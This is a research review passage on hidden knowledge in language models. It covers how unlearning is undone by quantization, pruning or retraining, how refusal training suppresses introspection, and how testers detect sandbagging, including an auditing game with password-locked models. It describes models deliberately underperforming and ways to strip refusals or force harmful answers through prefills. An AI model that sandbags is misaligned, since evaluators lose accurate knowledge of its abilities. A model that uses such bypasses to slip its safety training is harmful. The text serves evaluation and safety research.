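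Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, measured how far several unlearning methods move a model's weights and found the changes 47 to 828 times smaller than the step between 4-bit values, so only about 0.1% to 2% of weights would round to a different value. But a weight that does so moves by a whole step, much further than unlearning moved it, so rounding does not simply restore the original model. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, offer another explanation, that unlearning works only within a narrow range of weights and rounding pushes the model out of it. Both explanations could be partly right.

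The size of the recovery depends on how researchers measure it. For word-for-word recall of the news articles, Wang and colleagues report that rounding raised the unlearned models' scores from 13% to 54% of the original model's score. They use the original's score before rounding. Compared with its score after rounding, the second figure would be about 92%. But a model that never trained on the articles also gets more than half of the rounded original's score, and the unlearned models recovered about 83% of the gap between those two models. The effect was much smaller in Sadhu and colleagues' tests on hazardous biology, where rounding raised scores by at most about 7 percentage points.

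### Pruning, edits and brief retraining

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge from a model with 7 billion weights. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.4% on a four-option multiple-choice test. The table shows its accuracy after two kinds of unlearning and after three kinds of interference.

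| Condition | RMU | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 29.9% | 29.5% |
| Some weights pruned | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| Some directions in the activations removed | 64.7% | 45.1% |
| Retrained on 10 examples of other material | 61.6% | 52.7% |

Pruning deleted 0.9% of the weights for RMU and 2.0% for preference optimisation. Neither deleting weights nor removing a direction can teach a model biology, so the knowledge must have survived unlearning, almost completely in the case of RMU. The lower figures for preference optimisation may mean that it removed more knowledge, or that Łucki and colleagues found less effective ways to undo it.

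*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding a direction chosen to reverse unlearning recovered far more knowledge than adding noise did. Targeted edits also outperformed noise on password-locked models.

Deeb and Roger tested unlearning with facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unconnected historical events, so that retraining a model on some wouldn't teach it the others. They made a model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. For facts from pretraining, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. This slightly overstates the recovery, because a model that guesses would get a quarter of the questions right. If the original scored 60%, for example, 88% of that would be 53%, which is about four-fifths of the way from 25% to 60%.

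They also checked that the retraining wasn't itself teaching the model the answers. When they used the same procedure on a model that had never seen the randomly generated birthdays, its accuracy rose to only 31%. In another test, they stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers and then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first. Retraining raised accuracy from 35% to 83%.

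The results differed when a model first learned the birthdays in fine-tuning and the whole model then unlearned them. With two of the three unlearning methods, accuracy recovered to less than 35% of the original accuracy. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make those changes easier to reverse. If so, tests that use invented facts may make unlearning look more thorough than it is on knowledge from pretraining.

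### What relearning speed can show

If unlearning only hides a fact, the model should relearn it with much less training than a model that never knew it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with a small model trained on English and Korean and another trained only on English. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs matched almost perfectly, even on Korean text. When they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. So two models can behave almost identically even when only one has a latent ability.

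Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a similar difference with medical knowledge. They compared two models with 1.8 billion weights each, one that had unlearned medicine and one trained from the start on data with the medical words removed. The unlearned model needed one-thirteenth as much medical text as the filtered one to catch up with an ordinary model. Its errors started much higher than the filtered model's but fell steeply almost as soon as training on that text began.

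Both experiments included a model that had never learned the material, which developers seldom have. Deeb and Roger point out that without such a model, developers can't tell how fast relearning must be to show that the knowledge was hidden. Some safeguards also work by slowing down fine-tuning, which could make hidden knowledge look absent. A model that has lost medical facts might still relearn them quickly because it has kept general skills that help, such as reading medical terms.

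The text used for retraining also affects how much forgotten knowledge returns. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model unlearn facts about invented authors, then tried to get it to give their full names again. Training it on the full names of different authors helped more than training it on other facts about the same authors. With one unlearning method, the names of different authors quickly restored some of the forgotten names, while the other facts about the same authors restored none. The form of the sentences evidently mattered more than their subject.

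Yoon and colleagues found that training on text about the forgotten subject loses most of its advantage in restoring knowledge when every set of text gets the same number of training updates and the best result during training is counted. In an earlier benchmark, such text had worked best, but the larger sets of text had also given the models more updates. On the Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as descriptions of Harry Potter. Filler contains no facts about Harry Potter, so the knowledge that came back must already have been in the model.

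*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests why training on unrelated text can restore unlearned knowledge. In networks small enough for researchers to read the weights, further training on unrelated material tended to move the weights back toward their values before unlearning, rather than in random directions.

A failed attempt at relearning is weaker evidence than a successful one. If a model hides each fact in a different place, retraining it on some facts may not restore the others. The tester may also have used sentences of the wrong form.

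### Making removal last

Unlearning done with some methods from 2026 survives quantization. Sadhu and colleagues choose a small part of the model that matters most for the unwanted answers, then enlarge every change there to at least one rounding step. In their main test, rounding lowered the score on hazardous biology by another 4 points, and the score on general knowledge stayed within 3 points of the original model's. Wang and colleagues simulate rounding during unlearning and change only the layers most responsible for the unwanted knowledge. Applied to one version of gradient ascent, their method reduced recall of the news articles after rounding from 33.8 to 22.2, close to the 18.5 of a model that never trained on them. But the score for knowledge that the model should have kept also fell, from 45.8 to 38.9.

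Surviving quantization doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, because a suppressor made of large weight changes would survive too. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also measured how much the parts of the model that had produced the unwanted answers still contributed to them, and found large changes.

Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, can remove unwanted knowledge more thoroughly. Lee and colleagues trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate an unlearned one. The new model learned the unlearned model's behavior but apparently not its hidden knowledge. It relearned the unwanted material much more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never learned it.

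Training a new model takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them through imitation. More damage made the removal more durable, but the repair took more computing. At the strongest setting, the result was as resistant as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much computing. That would still be a huge amount for a large model. Their language experiment used models with only 100 million weights.

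*DUET* (2026) describes a weaker use of imitation, in which a model is trained to behave as if its prompt told it to avoid a subject. When the instruction was only in the prompt, adding a second instruction to ignore it raised the score on Harry Potter questions from 4.5 to 37.6. After the training, adding the second instruction raised the score only from 6.0 to 7.3. However, a model that withstands such prompts can still recover the knowledge after a little retraining.

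The most reliable way to keep knowledge out of a model is never to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering documents about hazardous biology out of the data. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, more than ten times what existing safeguards could withstand. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly revived the knowledge in circuit-broken models but had no effect on the filtered models, which had never learned it.

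Rathi and Radford filtered individual words and word fragments, which removes less harmless text than deleting whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text so poorly that an ordinary model could match it with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. The filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and lost a little ability in biology, but not in unrelated subjects.

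Filtering also has limits. It can't help with a model that already exists, because developers have to decide what to leave out before training. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, even though the models hadn't learned the facts in training.

### Side effects

Unlearning often affects knowledge that the model should keep. In Zhang and colleagues' news experiment, gradient ascent with a drift penalty cut the score for such knowledge from 55.2 to 23.1. Rounding the unlearned model raised the score to 45.8, close to the original model's score of 48.2 after rounding. The unlearning had therefore hidden much of this knowledge too, rather than destroying it.

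Unlearning can do more damage when developers try to remove facts that the model never knew. *Confess What You Know* (2026) compares a run that included such facts with one that didn't. The model gave answers it should have kept an average probability of 0.49 in the first run and 0.89 in the second. But the 0.49 was measured later in training, so the unknown facts may not account for the whole difference.

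Scores on other tests sometimes rise after unlearning. Qwen2.5 averaged 55.5% across five general tests before Yang and colleagues' unlearning, and between 50.0% and 60.0% afterwards, depending on the method. The increases may not come from the removal itself, because the models also trained on other multiple-choice questions to preserve what they knew, and that practice could have helped. Smaller gains may mean nothing. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that adding a new component to an unlearning method raised 8 of 13 scores, but rightly treats this as no change because every difference was small enough to be chance.

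Unlearning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that nobody targeted. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes using unlearning to stop models refusing requests about cybersecurity. The models also refused fewer requests in an unrelated safety category. Further training restored many of the refusals, but not all.

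## What else does safety training suppress?

Unlearning can weaken a model's refusals on subjects that nobody targeted, so refusals on different subjects probably depend on some of the same internal mechanisms. If other abilities depend on these mechanisms, safety training may affect those abilities too.

Refusing a task is different from being unable to do it. A model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock may know how, and may explain it if asked slightly differently, while a model that never learned about locks can't explain it however the question is worded. Test scores can hide this difference. If a test marks refusals as wrong, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and refuses the rest gets the same 60% as a model that answers all 100 and gets 40 wrong.

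Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in the residual stream accounts for much of a chat model's tendency to refuse. Activations along this *refusal direction* differ between harmful and harmless requests. When the researchers removed it, models refused far fewer harmful requests but kept their general abilities, so they must already have been able to do what they had refused to do. But the researchers named the direction after the effect they were looking for, and it may have others.

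### Injected thoughts

Safety training may also affect what models report about themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced a way to test such reports. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded a model's activations when the prompt asked about a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a vector that represented bread. Lindsey then added this vector to the model's activations in a separate conversation, where the prompt explained that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. The conversation never mentioned bread, so the model had to rely on its altered activations to identify the word.

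Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part. Versions of them that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did better, though some also reported injected thoughts when there were none.

It's debatable whether this is introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that four models often misidentified the effects of an unusual prompt as an injection. The models may detect only that something is odd, not that someone has changed their activations. That would still be an ability that training could suppress.

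In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers removed the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights. They suspected that models learn during refusal training to deny having thoughts, and therefore also deny noticing injected ones. They used 500 concepts, and another language model judged the answers.

| Result | Original model | Refusal direction removed |
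|---|---|---|
| Injections detected | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0% | 7.3% |
| Injections detected and correctly named | 4.6% | 24.1% |

The researchers also removed the refusal direction from four other models, with 8 to 32 billion weights each. At each model's best setting, the gap between detections and false alarms widened by at least 14.6 percentage points. Removing a random direction mostly didn't help.

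The injections in the table were fairly weak, because stronger ones made the edited Gemma incoherent. When the injections were twice as strong, the original Gemma detected about 38% of them and gave no false alarms. So it showed some of its ability without having anything removed.

The researchers also tested their explanation by training five models to prefer answers that affirmed having internal states over answers that denied having them. Most of the models then detected more injections, with few extra false alarms. Training them to sound more emotional, by contrast, made them report many injections that hadn't happened. These results support the idea that the models' tendency to deny having internal states was suppressing their reports of injections.

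Gemma's base model couldn't detect injections. It claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one. The researchers also tested OLMo 3.1, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. Its ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers to the same prompt. Post-training therefore seems to have both created the ability and suppressed it.

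Part of the mechanism is a set of components that push Gemma to answer "No" by default, and an injected concept normally makes them less active. When the researchers held fewer than 200 of these components at their usual values during injections, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The most important components behaved much the same after the researchers removed the refusal direction, so this direction probably suppresses reports in some other way.

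### Sensitivity or willingness?

Removing the refusal direction increased both detections and false alarms. Gemma may have become better at telling trials with an injection from trials without one, or it may only have become more willing to say yes. A model that always said yes would detect every injection without being able to tell the trials apart.

Psychologists separate sensitivity from willingness with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

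d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of injections that the model detects. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A model that says yes equally often with and without an injection has a d′ of 0.

The researchers compared hits and false alarms by subtracting one from the other, so the d′ values here are a separate calculation from their published percentages. After the removal,

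d′ = z(63.8%) − z(7.3%) = 0.35 − (−1.45) ≈ 1.8

Before the removal, z(hit rate) was −1.24. The observed false-alarm rate was 0%, which would make d′ infinite. The true rate was probably small but not zero, and d′ depends heavily on its value.

| Assumed true false-alarm rate before removal | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.3% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 1.85 | 1.8 |

If the true rate was 1%, Gemma became considerably more sensitive, but if it was 0.1%, Gemma's sensitivity hardly changed and the model only became more likely to say yes. We can't tell from the detection figures alone which rate is right.

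The middle row is based on *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), which gave the same Gemma model a version of the test with images. The model reported an injected thought in 3 of 972 trials without one. That would suggest a modest rise in sensitivity, but the false-alarm rate depends heavily on the prompt's wording. With a reworded prompt, the model reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects when nothing had been injected.

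More trials without an injection would give a better estimate of the false alarm rate. In 1,000 such trials with the original prompt, we would expect about ten false alarms if the true rate were 1% and about one if it were 0.1%.

If sensitivity turned out not to have changed, the removal would still have revealed a latent ability. Gemma would have been able to tell the trials apart equally well before the removal, but would have kept answering no.

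The naming result supports this reading. A model is very unlikely to guess an injected concept by luck, so many of Gemma's extra detections must have drawn on real information about the injection. But better naming doesn't show that sensitivity rose. An injected concept makes the model more likely to mention that concept, so a model that says yes for any reason will often go on to name the right one. When Gemma reported a thought, it was slightly less likely to name it correctly after the removal (38%) than before (43%). When the researchers started the original Gemma's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time with the stronger injections. So the original model often had information about the concept but didn't report it.

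A change of prompt can also bring out such reports. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected one of nine concepts into a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. Under some prompts, the model's answers and intermediate layers carried information about which concept it was. Explaining in the prompt how introspection might work raised the model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*), so the ability counts as withheld.

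A test without a yes-or-no question could better separate a model's sensitivity to injected concepts from its willingness to report them. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model to identify the position or say that there was no injection. Being more willing to report a change doesn't help a model choose the right position. Gemma 3 12B chose correctly in 66% of trials with an injection, compared with 10% expected from guessing among the positions. Researchers could run this test with and without the refusal direction, and compare accuracy only when the model names a position.

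Zou and colleagues also found that some attention heads influence whether a model reports an injection, while one or two others help determine which position it names. Restoring the first group's normal outputs suppressed the reports, even when the second group still supplied the position. A model can therefore have information about an injection and still answer that there wasn't one.

Some models seem to lack the ability entirely. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight models with up to 15 billion weights, and none could report changes to its own activations better than chance. But a model fine-tuned to make such reports reached a d′ of 5.15. In another Gemma experiment, researchers trained a single vector on 8,000 labelled examples and added it to the model's activations, which raised detection by about 75 percentage points without causing false alarms. They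 describe this as drawing out a latent ability, but some of it could be new, since training can evidently build such an ability.

### Words the model didn't choose

Removing the refusal direction can also make a model worse at reporting on itself. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) pushed ten models into answering harmful requests by using prefills, which are reply openings that someone else writes and the model then continues. They then asked each model whether it had meant to give that answer or had given it by accident.

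The researchers measured the recognition gap, which is the percentage of ordinary replies a model claimed as intended minus the percentage of prefilled replies it claimed as intended. Qwen3 14B claimed 84% of its ordinary replies and 42% of the prefilled ones, a gap of 42 points. The table shows how the gap changed when the researchers removed either the refusal direction or a random direction.

| Model | Original gap | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed (average of ten) |
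|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 |

Without the refusal direction, all five models almost stopped distinguishing prefilled replies from their own. In Qwen3 14B, removing a random direction had just as strong an effect, so its result is little evidence that refusal in particular is responsible. Gemma 3 27B gives the clearest evidence that it is, because only removing the refusal direction made the model distinguish the replies less. Gemma 3 27B also detected many more injected thoughts after the same kind of removal.

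A change in Llama's willingness to claim replies can't explain the loss. Before the removal, it claimed 56% of its ordinary replies and 29% of the prefilled ones, for a d′ of about 0.7. Afterwards it claimed 61% of both, for a d′ of 0. This calculation is more reliable than the one for injected thoughts because none of the percentages is close to zero.

Some models probably recognise prefilled text by its harmfulness. When Nguyen and colleagues used harmless prefills, the gaps in the two smaller Qwen models disappeared. If a model no longer refuses harmful requests, a harmful reply no longer looks out of character. Claiming that reply as its own may not be a mistake, since the edited model might have written something similar without the prefill. But Gemma 3 27B's gap grew to 34 points with harmless prefills, so it must have used some other clue as well.

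### The safety tax

The refusal direction doesn't seem to hide much general knowledge. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it, scores on MMLU exam questions changed by at most 2.1 points, and the largest change was a drop. But safety training usually alters much more than one direction, and can make models worse at reasoning.

Safety training can make a model worse at other tasks, an effect researchers call the *safety tax* or alignment tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions.

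In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety training reduces accuracy in models that reason in writing before they answer. They trained one such model, with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe replies. One version of the training data had a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal, and the other had much longer reasoning. The table shows the model's average accuracy on three maths and science tests, and how often it gave harmful answers to harmful questions.

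| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Trained with short reasoning | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Trained with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training with short reasoning almost eliminated harmful answers but also halved the model's accuracy. The model may have lost the ability to solve the problems, or it may have learned to think briefly about everything and still be able to solve them when made to reason at length. We can't tell which from these scores.

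Later work suggests that developers can avoid much of this loss of reasoning ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same kind of short refusals but limited the change to each weight matrix to a single simple pattern. Three models with 7 to 14 billion weights became about as safe as with full training, and their reasoning stayed close to its original level, sometimes slightly worse and sometimes slightly better. If a single direction accounts for much of a model's tendency to refuse, it makes sense that a small change to the weights is enough. However, the method was less effective at preserving the ability to follow instructions.

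The loss of reasoning ability also depends on the training examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning suffers more when safety examples differ more from the model's own way of writing. Rewriting the short refusals to match the model improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with training on the originals. Huang and colleagues had seen a hint of this when a DeepSeek model trained on safety examples from a related model lost only one point on a science test, though it also became less safe than the others. *ThinkSafe* (2026) goes further and has the model generate its own safety examples. A very small Qwen model trained this way was safer than one trained with a form of reinforcement learning, and reasoned about as well.

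*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as any fall in reasoning performance after safety training. The evidence suggests that the tax can be large but depends mostly on how developers carry out the training.

### Confidence and variety

Post-training can also make a model's confidence less informative. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. Base models are often fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but post-training tends to make them overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points. But it also raised calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in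 a chat format added another 2.7 points to the calibration error.

Some kinds of training damage calibration more than others. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that the base version of Mistral 7B and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both better calibrated than a version that had also been trained with DPO. Training on example answers penalises misplaced confidence, whereas DPO only teaches the model to prefer one answer to another. OLMo began to detect injected thoughts at the DPO stage, so DPO may improve one form of self-knowledge while damaging another.

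*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that calibration suffers because developers seldom measure it. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model scores higher by guessing confidently.

Post-training doesn't have to make calibration worse. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that training towards slightly less than complete certainty reduced calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports that using the model's own confidence as a reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy. All these comparisons concern post-training in general, so they don't show that learning to refuse harms calibration.

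The evidence that post-training makes answers less varied is less direct. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites earlier findings that reinforcement learning from human feedback can "collapse" the range of answers a model gives. Its own comparison of Llama 2 before and after such training found a slightly different effect, which was that the chat model's answers and calibration were more sensitive to how a question was worded. If post-training does narrow the range of answers, it would lower scores most on tests that give a model several attempts at each problem, because the model would be more likely to repeat the same mistake.

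## How can a tester tell a withheld ability from other gains?

If a model's test score rises after someone disturbs or removes part of it, the model may have been withholding an ability. But the tester may also have picked a copy that scored well by chance, or the model may have started answering in the format the test required. A tester who doesn't know the model's history has to use the results to distinguish between these explanations.

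### What a gain proves

Suppose a tester makes 500 randomly altered copies of a model and keeps the best one. The random changes don't depend on the questions, so only the tester's choice can give the chosen copy new information about the right answers. Choosing one of 500 copies conveys log₂(500), or about 9 bits. The answer to a four-option question takes 2 bits, so 9 bits could specify only four answers.

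If the original model guesses but the chosen copy gets 70% of 200 new questions right, the copy must be using something the network already held. Answers that accurate contain about 130 bits of information. The tester's choice carries far too little information to have supplied them, and the tester chose the copy before seeing the new questions.

The same reasoning applies to removing parts. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter chose up to three attention heads from at most 672, which gave them about 50 million possible choices, or 26 bits. With the chosen heads removed, SmolLM3 answered 131 more of 1,000 new sums correctly.

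Training can add a lot of information to a model, but sometimes very little is enough to make it good at a task. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how short a program can be and still adapt a model to a task. Before adaptation, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on grade-school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of 545 characters of text, raised the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3's score to 72.2%. That seems like too little information to teach a model maths, so OLMo had probably learned most of what it needed in pretraining.

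The argument gets weaker as the intervention gets larger. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić trained one vector for each layer of a model and added it to the activations, using the same vectors for every question. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, matching the gain from a common form of fine-tuning. Because the vectors never change, any difference between the answers to two questions must come from the model's own processing. But even in a small Qwen model, the vectors contain about 40,000 numbers, which can store a lot of new information. When the researchers trained vectors on an arbitrary table of words that the models couldn't have known, the models learned the table.

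Gröger and colleagues also tried their method on versions of OLMo 2 saved during pretraining. On science questions, the vectors did no better than always giving the most common answer until OLMo had processed 105 billion tokens, so they could apparently bring out this ability only after pretraining had produced it. Fine-tuning a version that had processed 9 billion tokens could make it write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while the vectors managed eight at most. When fine-tuning succeeds, some of the ability may therefore be new.

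As far as anyone knows, none of these models was hiding anything. A gain on new questions shows that an ability was latent, but showing that the model was withholding it takes more evidence. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola argue that sandbagging can't explain why random noise improved their models. Their best evidence is that noise also helped the base version of OLMo 3, whose training data and methods are public and show no sign of deliberate sandbagging. They also note that noise usually helped more than having the original model answer many times and vote. This is a weaker argument, because voting wouldn't correct the wrong answers of a model that consistently withheld an ability.

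Gan and Isola then looked at what had improved. On grade-school maths, 50 altered copies of a small Qwen model reached 86.7% by voting. Of this score, 19.0 percentage points came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems it had got wrong. Most of the gain therefore came from correcting the format, and some of the rest may have come from voting.

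### The best of many tries

Before asking what caused a gain, the tester has to make sure it is real. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions scores 25% on average, with a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points

On a single try, it will score 33% or more less than one time in 20. But the best of 500 independent tries will typically be about 3.04 standard errors above the average, so its expected score is

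25% + 3.04 × 4.3% ≈ 38%

A tester who reported only the best copy would seem to have raised the model's score by half, although every copy was guessing. Shorter tests make the problem worse. The best of 500 guessers would score about 50% on a test with 30 questions, compared with about 29% on one with 1,000.

*Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a simple correction, comparing the best result with the best score expected from the same number of random guessers. On 100 yes-or-no questions, taking the best of ten tries raises this baseline from 50% to 57.5%.

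Altered copies of the same model are not fully independent. If the noise is weak, most copies give the same answers to most questions, so 500 copies have fewer chances of a lucky score than 500 independent guessers. If any two copies' scores have a correlation of 0.5, for example, the expected best score falls from 38% to about 34%, and if all the copies give identical answers, it falls to 25%. The correction for 500 independent guessers is therefore too strict for such copies, and the right one depends on how similar they are.

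The tester can check whether a copy was merely lucky by testing it on new questions. A lucky copy will go back to scoring about 25% on average, while one that really improved will keep its advantage. The tester has to choose one copy before this second test, because trying several on the new questions and reporting the best would again favor lucky copies.

### What the other checks rule out

If removing certain attention heads raises the score, the tester should also try removing random heads, with the same number from each layer. If that raises the score just as much, the gain comes from damage in general or from damage to those layers, not from anything special about the chosen heads. Niyigaba and colleagues drew 20 random sets for each of their controls and compared the chosen heads with the average. That is a fairly weak test, since about half of all random sets would beat the average.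 Beating all 20 is a better standard for small gains, because a set that was no better than random would do so only about once in 21 tries.

The tester should also make the same change when the model is doing its best. If the gain comes from removing interference, it should appear in that condition too. Niyigaba and colleagues' ablations passed this test. The test is less informative when the model's accuracy in that condition is already close to 100%, because accuracy then has little room to rise.

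A score far below chance reveals a model's knowledge without altering the model. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) notes that psychologists use the same principle in symptom validity tests, which help show whether a patient is exaggerating an impairment. On 100 four-option questions, a guesser would get 12 or fewer right only about once in 1,000 tries. A tester scoring a language model should leave out replies in the wrong format, because these can also push a score below chance.

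A score near chance doesn't prove that a model is ignorant. *Below-Chance Blindness* reports that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) therefore looks for shifts in the positions a model chooses. A tester can measure these shifts by shuffling the options.

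The chance level can also be higher than it looks. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, a small Qwen model sorted chemical reactions into ten classes. Voting over many of its answers scored at most 6.9%, while voting over selected noisy copies of the model scored 24.9%. This gain doesn't show a large hidden ability in chemistry, because the copies chose the most common class for 76% of the reactions, and always choosing that class would have scored 31.9%.

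Testing the model on other tasks can reveal a trade-off. Gan and Isola found that the noise that most improved performance on one task tended to worsen it on others. Restoring a withheld ability shouldn't require losing another, although a crude method may do some damage.

Of these checks, only a score far below chance can show that a model was *withholding* an ability. Otherwise, the tester needs a condition in which the model shows the ability without any intervention, such as a prompt that contains the password. That prompt and the one that gets a low score must be equally helpful. If the first includes a worked example or clearer instructions, the model may have scored low on the second only because it was confused. A tester without the password has to search for a prompt that works, and trying many prompts creates the same risk of a lucky result as trying many copies.

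### The UK auditing game

In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues reported how well people could detect sandbagging. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Their study was a game between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to say which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tasks, and Oak only on cybersecurity challenges that required software tools. The other three were benign, but the red team could give any of the models odd habits that didn't affect their scores. The red team also successfully designed the models to get past some of the detectors it expected the blue team to use.

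The blue team could compare the five models with a smaller Llama model that it knew was benign. In the first phase, it spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the team's probability that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for a benign one.

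| Model | Truth | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct answers on average. The game is too small to give a reliable error rate, and Taylor and colleagues suspect that the blue team exaggerated its confidence because the rules rewarded doing so. But the blue team had done better in a practice round with simpler models, where it caught one of two sandbagging models and accused none of the benign ones.

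Yew shows how easily expectations can mislead a tester. It was the same small Llama model the blue team was using for comparison, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The blue team expected a model of its apparent size to be more capable, so its ordinary mistakes looked suspicious.

Changing the prompt also misled the team, because benign models often improved as much as sandbagging ones, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task.

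### One correct demonstration

The most useful method in the second phase was training a model on a single correct solution to a test problem. This restored Cedar's full performance on every task where it had been underperforming. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's cybersecurity challenges, but Taylor and colleagues found after the game that it would have worked there too.

The gain from training overstated how much ability Oak had been withholding. Training on the demonstration raised its cybersecurity score by about 35 percentage points, but the password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain must have come from something other than removing the lock. The red team's earlier training had left Oak worse than the original Llama model even with the password (41% compared with 56%), and the demonstration may have repaired some of that damage.

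Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the Llama model used for comparison gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Some of these gains could be luck, because the blue team saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one that scored best on the test.

The largest false alarm came from noughts and crosses, where most models scored close to 100% after training on one successful game. Their opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could score this well by repeating the game it had seen. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the model had a latent ability to play.

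### Noise, probes and direct questions

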